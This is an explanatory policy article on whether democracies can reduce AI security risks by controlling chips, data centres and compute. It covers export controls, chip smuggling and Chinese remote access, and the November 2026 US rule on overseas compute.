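# Can a democracy reduce national security risks from advanced AI by controlling AI infrastructure?

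## What does it mean to control AI infrastructure?

AI infrastructure consists of the specialised chips that run AI, the data centres that house them, and the power and networks that both need. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and companies in the United States and partner countries design and build nearly all of the most advanced chips. Many policymakers, researchers and AI companies argue that this position lets democracies contain the dangers of advanced AI, such as help with making biological weapons, or warfare in which software selects targets faster than people can follow. Critics doubt that the position gives democracies that much leverage, and some think that trying to keep it creates new dangers.

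People on both sides of the debate often mean different things by "control". A country can have the world's best chip factories but hardly any AI data centres, or it can have large data centres full of foreign-owned chips. To distinguish these kinds of control, we need to know what the chips do and who handles them at each stage.

### Compute, training and weights

Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. Many published figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* lists examples such as Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them all into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Google's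 TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it rates a chip by peak speed and ignores its memory and software, which also affect how much useful work it does.

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, thousands of chips process a huge body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's answers improve. Inference is running the finished model. When someone sends a question, chips in a data centre compute the answer from the weights. One answer takes very little compute compared with training, but popular services produce a great many answers. OpenAI, which serves around a billion users, used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing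 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, and training one takes a very large cluster of chips. Training produces a file containing the model's weights, and anyone who has this file can run the model on their own chips without the original cluster. Some developers therefore guard their weights and sell access over the internet, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes as training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, using a fraction of the original compute.

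Chips attract so much attention from governments because they do not spread as easily as files, data and algorithms. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that a cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it draws so much power, and that suppliers can refuse to hand over chips and inspectors can count them. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how governments regulate compute. They also note that rules aimed at big clusters miss some specialised systems that do impressive things with little compute.

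### How a chip reaches a customer

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs its Blackwell chips but has no factory to make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and according to Epoch AI it manufactures almost all AI chips. To print the circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. The processor needs fast memory beside it, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, also happens largely in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks circuits, memory and packaging separately because a shortage of any one of them holds up finished chips.

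Other companies build the chips into servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico. Mexico supplies roughly a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. The United States cannot yet make nearly as much of this hardware as it uses, and it imported more than $450 billion of computer hardware and semiconductors in 2025. New American factories will take several years to reduce this dependence on imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion*.

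The servers go into a data centre, where the scarce resource is a power connection. A large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, according to estimates in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that urges democracies to build more compute together. Chips and servers make up about 80 percent of the capital cost and sell at similar prices everywhere, so a country competes for data centres mainly by connecting them to power quickly.

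Finally, cloud companies rent out the chips by the hour or under long contracts. The largest in the United States are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These four and Meta, which buys chips on the same scale but has no cloud business, are called "hyperscalers". Two of the best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware their models depend on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller firm called CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon.

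### Making, owning, hosting and using

A government whose companies make AI chips, or the machines that make them, has power over future supply. The Netherlands and Taiwan have a lot of this power, although they host little of the world's AI compute. It works slowly, because chips already delivered keep running after shipments stop. Operators replace servers every three to six years, so the full effect takes that long.

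Ownership gives faster control. The company that owns the chips decides where to install them and whom to serve, and it can cut off a customer in minutes. It is also subject to its home country's law wherever its equipment is, so that country's government can influence how equipment abroad is used.

Hosting data centres gives a government the ordinary powers a state has over things on its soil. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors write that it can, for example, tax the operator, require it to take local partners, keep certain data inside the country, and inspect the site. They also note that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely foreign-operated, and that Kenya gets no automatic say over the models customers train in it.

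Whoever rents AI chips makes the initial choice of what to run on them, and may do so from another continent. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, explained in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that nobody needs an AI chip in their basement, as they would a missile, because they can "dial in remotely". A government can direct this use only where it is the customer, or where its law binds the owner or customer and it has some way to check compliance. Engineers who write about "sovereignty" take a similar view. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as operational control, which is the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it and carry them out. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that countries tend to overestimate their control when they judge it by where their data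 is stored.

### An American chip in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American cloud company buys Nvidia Blackwell chips made by TSMC, ships them to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and rents them to an Indian company that is training a model. Only the Indian customer is invented. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a plan for the Emirates to import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and that November the United States authorised G42, an Emirati firm, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, as MEI's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports.

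The American government has the most control over chips before they ship. It has required licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates since 2023, and it can refuse a licence or attach conditions. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, it still has authority over their American owner and over the next shipment. A November 2026 rule relies on this authority. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that rents Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, and that existing operators who fail to get one within ninety days risk losing future deliveries. The Indian company falls outside the rule unless it is Chinese-owned or passes the compute on to a Chinese firm. Washington cannot send inspectors into the building without Emirati consent, or fetch the chips back.

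Taiwan's government could stop the chips at the border. Once they have left, it can only influence what TSMC sells next, and it shares that influence with the United States, whose export rules apply to Taiwanese factories. When the same November rule tightened the checks on chips that Chinese companies design and have others manufacture, TSMC and the Korean firm Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to ChinaTalk, which cites the Financial Times.

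The Emirates can inspect the site, tax it and set rules for the data in it. Officials there can direct the state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, so they can presumably have the electricity cut off as well. The government could even seize the chips. The data centre would then keep working for some years, but the government would get no replacement chips or help from the manufacturer, and it would lose the American goodwill on which the whole campus depends. It is unclear how the government would weigh those losses, since CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the Emirates as seeking good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A host also cannot guarantee that the site is safe. During the war of 2026, an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre, and Iran's military threatened the one that OpenAI and its partners are building in the Emirates.

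India's government can forbid the Indian company to send certain data abroad or build certain kinds of model, but it cannot keep the chips switched on if the owner, the host or the US government wants them off. Countries that rely on foreign compute for their armed forces worry about this most, because they may lose access in the very crisis they wanted it for.

When training ends, the Indian company can download the weights and run the model somewhere else. After that, no government can affect the model by giving orders about the chips in Abu Dhabi. The controls work during training and, later, wherever someone needs a lot of compute to run the model for many users.

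### Who has the compute

The shares of AI compute cited most often in this debate describe where it is hosted. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors put about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in the United States in 2025, 14 percent in China and less than 5 percent in the European Union. The first two figures closely match Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters as of May 2025, and probably derive from it. That count rests on a list of sites that researchers compiled from public evidence. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *GPU Clusters* that the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

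Epoch AI has since tried two other methods. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate which countries chips end up in. For its count by owner, Epoch AI started from what Nvidia and the other chip sellers earn, then divided the chips among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. A fourth figure, from the insurer Allianz Trade and reported in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, is a count of data centres. People often confuse it with the other figures, although most data centres are small or do no AI work.

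| What the count covers | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI chip clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute since 2022, by country where it ended up (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute, by home country of the owner (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | over 70% (five hyperscalers alone) | just over 5% |
| Data centres of every kind, by number (Insurance Business) | 2026 | 45% | no figure |

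The American share hardly changes across the first three rows, while China's falls by two-thirds, partly because of what each method leaves out. The ownership count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) omits smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, or about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is another 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), ChinaTalk tried to count everything, including rented chips, and reached 2.8 million, but cautioned that the true number is "unknowable for any tight ranges". Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

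All these figures go out of date quickly because the amount of new computing capacity that chip makers sell doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A snapshot from May 2025 therefore predates most of the chips now in use. The newer customs-based count is the better guide to hosting, and the American share in it is about the same.

Governments own little AI infrastructure. In the cluster data, the private sector's share of capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, as companies expanded much faster than public laboratories. The five American hyperscalers held 63 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, some five million H100-equivalents, which is several times as much as all Chinese companies combined by the same count. That count treats companies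 as Chinese if they are based in China, whether or not the state owns them.

The owners' shares also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among the frontier developers, used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together used less than half. The rest went to other cloud customers and to work such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts. A handful of private companies own most of the compute in the United States, and the American government has authority over it through the laws that bind those companies and their customers.

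## Why might a large share of compute lower security risks?

People who want democracies to hold most of the world's compute usually argue for one part of the case at a time, such as export controls or faster construction of data centres. The full argument has five premises:

1. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute, both for training and for serving many users. This is an empirical premise, and it can become less true over time, because better algorithms and chips let developers reach the same ability with less hardware.
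2. Governments can count AI chips, find out where they are, and withhold them. This is also empirical. It fails to the extent that smugglers get chips through, or that buyers who cannot purchase chips can rent them.
3. A democracy that holds most of the compute can therefore keep chips from rivals, regulate the people who use them, gain time to prepare defences, and influence what other countries agree to. This is partly empirical and partly political. The American government needs legal authority before it can make a cloud company report on its customers, and it needs Emirati consent before it can inspect a building in Abu Dhabi.
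4. The democracy will use these powers to reduce risk. This is a political premise. A government could instead leave its companies alone, trade away its export controls for some unrelated concession, or turn AI on its own citizens.
5. The dangers in question depend on large amounts of compute. This is empirical, and the answer may differ between cyberattack, biological weapons and automated warfare.

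Part of the argument can still hold if one premise fails. A country with a large share of compute might hold back a rival's army even if it never regulates its own AI companies. But if a small model on a few chips is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, owning most of the world's big clusters does little to prevent that.

### Four ways to use compute

Denial means keeping chips from rivals. A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or spend longer training large ones, and has less compute left for experiments and for serving users. A chip shortage also limits how many copies of a model an army can run at once, so denial can weaken a rival even after it has obtained a good model.

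Oversight means regulating those who use the chips. Sastry and colleagues sketch several ways to do it. Cloud companies could report how much compute their customers use for training. An international registry could record who has which chips. For especially risky training runs, several parties might each have to approve before the chips would start. The authors disagree about which measures would be desirable, and they describe many as rough ideas that need more research.

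Lead time is the time between when a democracy's developers build a model with a dangerous ability and when others do. Defenders can use it to study the ability and fix the weaknesses it exposes. The developer has to guard the weights in the meantime, because others would get the ability immediately if the model were stolen or published. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may have more effect on when people get an ability, and who gets it, than on whether anyone does. If they are right, denying other countries chips mainly gains lead time, because a country that lacks the chips for a given model today will later have enough for an equally good one.

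A country that supplies chips other governments need can bargain for something in return, such as inspections or safety tests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host a lot of compute to OPEC's oil exporters. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply would give a country influence if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. By the same reasoning, each American data centre built in the Emirates gives the Emirates more influence over the United States.

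A government cannot use all these powers fully at once. Once it has cut a rival off, it can no longer threaten to withhold shipments. It can only offer to resume sales, which would weaken denial. Denial can also reduce its oversight. A Chinese company that rents chips from an American cloud provider leaves records with that provider, and if it loses access, it has a reason to move to chips that no American can monitor. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls encourage other countries to build a supply chain without American parts.

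### Where the argument came from

The researcher Tim Hwang wrote about the importance of compute in 2018. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than other inputs to AI: large clusters are hard to hide (detectability), suppliers can withhold chips (excludability), inspectors can count chips (quantifiability), and a handful of companies dominate the supply.

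The authors rated compute "high" on all four properties, and gave no "high" to data, algorithms or skilled people. These ratings are their own judgements, but there is some historical support for them. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm can easily pass it on, whereas two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. The authors also note that an inspector who finds a data centre learns little about the models inside it. To learn more, the inspector needs the operator to report what the computers are doing, which raises privacy concerns.

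This reasoning does not require the compute to belong to a democracy, or to any one country. Sastry and colleagues address "policymakers" in general, including AI companies and international coalitions, and they list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. The idea that one country should hold as much compute as possible comes from other sources.

President Biden made building AI in the United States national policy on 14 January 2025, in the executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He wrote that this would help prevent adversaries from getting and using powerful future systems, and would keep the country from depending on other countries' infrastructure. He told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could have frontier data centres running by the end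 of 2027. He also asked for better security at AI laboratories and more work on the risks of future models.

When Biden stated the order's purpose, he did not explain how a data centre in the United States keeps an adversary from building its own. Presumably it helps by keeping model weights where American law can protect them and by using chips that could otherwise go abroad. The second effect matters only while chips are scarce.

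President Trump revoked the order six months later because of its diversity and climate requirements, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). In his replacement order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), he promised to put the United States "further into the lead" on technologies essential to national security, partly through AI data centres. Both presidents treated domestic data centres as a matter of national security, though they disagreed about the conditions for building them.

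In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep the chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which sold data services to AI developers and the American military. They rely on deterrence for a rival as strong as China, and they expect the great powers to share an interest in keeping AI weapons from terrorists.

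One plan for controlling chips borrows from the controls on nuclear material. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips are still there, and would verify that old chips are out of use. A chip could also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points, and switch itself off if it was in the wrong country.

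### Three versions from 2026

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies should hold a lead over China in AI. The company says that Chinese developers have world-class talent and fall short only on compute, and that they stay close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies closed those routes, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then not match a major American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. That lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI and give Washington more influence over Beijing in talks about AI and trade.

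Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chips, measures against distillation, and support for American AI exports. It has a commercial interest in these policies, because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones and action against distillation would protect its product. All of the policies apply to foreign competitors or markets, and none would bind an American developer. The paper is therefore useful on denial, lead time and bargaining power, but offers little on oversight.

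Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, filled much of that gap a month later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He calls for independent testing of every model above a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

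Amodei is also less willing to take a democracy's good conduct for granted. He worries that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that officials could use AI to learn intimate details of every citizen's life. He doubts that either governments or companies can be fully trusted with such AI. His remedies include banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and limiting the government's purchase of personal data. These laws would be just as useful in a country with hardly any chips, so holding compute does not by itself make a government behave well.

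Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely than democracies to have a catastrophic AI accident because they suppress dissent and hide bad news, which contributed to disasters such as Chernobyl. This argument is reasonable for political systems in general, but it applies less well to any particular democracy, which may have a free press and still leave its AI companies unregulated.

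Anthropic also disagrees with Phillips-Robins and colleagues about how much the United States can do alone. Anthropic writes of "the US and its allies", but in its favourable scenario every leading AI developer is American. The allies contribute chip technology, join the export controls, and adopt American AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States cannot build enough data centres by itself. AI data centres may need more than 100 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2030, while the American grid added only the equivalent of about 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. Opposition to new data centres is growing in several states, and some foreign customers have to keep their data in their own countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore want a loose network of partners who build in many countries, without a formal organisation.

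Amodei proposes a coalition with stricter terms. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries, and each would have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards, and he hopes every country eventually would. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more cautious about the Gulf monarchies, which they would work with but warn against relying on heavily because of their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the danger of war.

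A coalition has more power stations and customers than any single country. It also has more places where chips can leak out, because keeping them from rivals depends on every member that handles them. An ally with large data centres also gains bargaining power over the United States. A purely national strategy would avoid these problems, but the United States cannot pursue one because it depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. In practice, it can only choose how much of the hosting to share with allies.

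### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Governments have tracked nuclear material for decades, and there has never been an act of nuclear terrorism. Inspectors pay special attention to enrichment because it largely determines how quickly a country could make a bomb. Officials can measure model training, as they can enrichment, and both require expensive equipment and a physical input that is hard to produce. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. According to Sastry and colleagues, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips have only one.

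The nuclear system took decades to build, largely in response to crises. It also had failures, such as not stopping North Korea from getting the bomb.

The comparison is weaker once chips leave the factory. Enriched uranium has few uses, and its level of enrichment shows roughly what it is for. Most power reactors need about 5 percent, and bombs about 90. Inspectors cannot tell what AI chips are for in the same way, because companies buy them by the million for ordinary commercial work, and the same chips could help train a frontier model the next day. Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to find out how it was being used. Chips also emit no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect them as they would nuclear material.

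A trained model is also easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself, since the finished product is the model. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip the training entirely, whereas someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb still has to find uranium. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. The developer cannot take the copies back, and each can be copied any number of times.

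Controls on chips also weaken faster than controls on uranium. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability falls as hardware and algorithms improve. A rule that covers only the largest clusters will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous systems each year. Officials could keep lowering the size threshold, but eventually they would be regulating ordinary computers.

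Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect model weights with better security and to detect and refuse dangerous requests. They also want AI chips to check their own location and disable themselves, which uranium cannot do. These measures make sense for models whose weights are secret, but they do not help with open-weight models, because any user can remove the safeguards.

The comparison with uranium is therefore weakest for terrorists, the group Hendrycks and colleagues mainly had in mind, because they can use a model that somebody else has trained. It is stronger for a state that wants to train its own frontier model, because the state must acquire many thousands of chips. Chip controls can still limit a terrorist group that needs to run a model on a large scale, for example to attack many computer networks at once.

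### Whom could each mechanism reach?

A government that controls compute has the most power over its own country's AI companies. If it passes the necessary laws, it can require them to report and test their models. It can also bargain with them by offering benefits in return for safety measures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest faster permits and grid connections for data centres that meet public goals, and a government could add safety conditions to such offers.

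American developers' lead may put the public at risk. But if they are a year ahead of foreign developers, their government has more room to delay a release while it tests the model, provided it learns about the model before release.

The four mechanisms do little to restrain the government itself. The officials who would need to be restrained are the ones who issue export licences and order inspections, and a larger share of compute gives them more power to misuse. Courts, legislatures and voters limit that power, and so, to some extent, do companies that own the chips and might refuse to serve the government.

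| Possible source of danger | Denial | Oversight | Lead time | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Yes, for chips it cannot make, smuggle or rent | Only where it uses chips or models from the democracy's companies | Yes, until it catches up or steals the weights | Yes, if it wants chips or fears exclusion |
| Terrorist group | Weak, because a published model can run on few chips | Yes, if it uses a monitored cloud service or a company's own model | Yes, if defenders prepare before the ability spreads | Only through states that shelter or supply it |
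| The democracy's own companies | Possible by law, though they already own most of the chips | Yes, given a law and the means to check compliance | Only as extra time to test models before release | Yes, through permits, power connections and public contracts |
| The democracy's own government | Only if companies refuse to serve it | Only through courts, legislatures and other independent bodies | No | Limited, through allies and companies whose help it needs |

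## Can a democracy keep its rivals away from advanced chips?

American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, but Chinese companies still have a lot of compute. ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, about an eighth of the world's total. Chinese companies rent more than a third of these in data centres abroad, and the US government did little to stop the renting until November 2026.

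### Chips, memory and machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which American technology needs an export licence. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Straits Times' *How the US will cut off China from more AI chips* explains that a chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power but had a lower connection speed. They were legal to sell to China and still very useful for AI.

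A year later, BIS closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection test, judged chips by computing power alone, and added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area. The rules also covered any company whose ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese firm could no longer buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia then designed the H20. It had about 15 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's H200 but high memory bandwidth, which made it weak for training and good for inference. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s to China before the American government stopped the sales in April 2025.

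In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Chinese factories make little of this memory. The oldest control is on chipmaking machines. 80,000 Hours, a charity that publishes research on AI risk, points out that since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China.

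The policy loosened in January 2026. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS dropped its presumption of refusing licences for certain chips and began to decide case by case. The government also approved sales of the H200, which is far better for training than any other chip on sale in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But by April Nvidia had earned nothing from these sales, because the Chinese government was keeping the chips out. The newsletter AI Central explains that the American terms required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad.

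### How Chinese companies got compute anyway

ChinaTalk estimated four routes separately, in H100-equivalents:

| Route | Median | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Chip companies' sales |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Units shipped, converted by specification |
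| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation based on known clusters abroad |

About 400,000 of the 460,000 legal H100-equivalents came from chips that Nvidia and its competitor AMD designed to fall just below the limits. Most of the rest were older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls began. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that also fall just under the limits. The cards are made for gaming and design, but the firms used them for AI.

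Smuggling is harder to measure, because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first started with the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The researchers adjusted the total for false allegations, for chips that never reached China, and for undetected diversion, guessing that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of it. Their estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

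For the other end, they multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got about 700,000. They averaged draws from the two simulations to get the median of 660,000. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were powerful Blackwells. The two methods give similar results, but each depends on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

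The figure for Chinese-made chips probably overstates what they can do. Huawei, the largest maker, supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as 77 percent of an H100 based on its specifications, but researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that it performs about 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Many of these chips are also only partly Chinese. A teardown of the 910C, cited in Epoch AI's report on Huawei, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

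Remote access is the largest route, and its size is the least certain. ChinaTalk listed the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, such as one in Malaysia involving Oracle and ByteDance, estimated a range of sizes for each, and added an allowance for undiscovered clusters. The four big American cloud companies would not say how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a lower estimate than ChinaTalk and expects remote access to make up a quarter of China's compute at the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

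Evidence suggests that Chinese developers can use distant chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Developers can also carry data by plane. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and carry it home.

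### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence for foreign data centres when an exporter knows that the site gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo.

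BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The limit of 12 million TPP is therefore equal to 758 H100s or, by the National Law Review's (2026) count, 334 of the newer B200s. This is why some news reports describe the limit as about 750 chips and others as about 330.

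It is possible to work out how large a model a company could train just below the limit. Suppose it rents 750 H100s for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. At their peak, the chips together do about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 percent of the peak:

7.4 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

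That is about a ninth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that outside researchers estimate were used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A company under this limit would need more than two years to match that training run. It could still adapt existing models and serve a modest number of users, but it could not train a frontier model soon enough to be useful.

The rule counts data centres together when they share work, even if only a network connects them. A company therefore can't lawfully rent 700 chips from each of several operators and combine them for one large training run. It could probably still use each rental separately to answer users' questions, since that doesn't require the sites to work together.

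A company that sells chips must also check the buyer's customers by obtaining the data centre's own records of whom it serves, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a violation. The data centre's operator is responsible too, even if it did not import the chips. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which may matter a lot to a company like ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

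The rule separately requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from these countries. American companies can receive chips there without this licence if their suppliers report the shipments every month.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably rent some compute in the United States already, but prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. That preference may now change. Chinese companies are looking for ways to rent in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties, according to *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street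 Journal report in Hindustan Times. People in the industry told the Journal that such deals would be risky and that clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find.

BIS may also lack the legal authority for part of the rule. It used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

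BIS has clearer legal authority to regulate sales of hardware. Before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that BIS could limit cloud services by attaching conditions to chip licences. Its authority to make foreign operators get a licence to keep using chips they already have is more doubtful, and WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the prohibition these licences would lift.

BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. The rule from that year barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now reads those words as covering chips in another country if a Chinese company uses more than half of the data centre's compute. The National Law Review predicts that this will surprise many companies, since BIS had not enforced the rule that way. BIS wants any company that broke the rule under this reading to report itself.

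### Are the new controls already slowing Chinese developers?

Reuters reported on 26 November that two leading Chinese developers faced delays (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried in The Business Times). Z.AI (also called Zhipu) had missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which rents compute for training and prefers overseas providers, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to compute abroad. Its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

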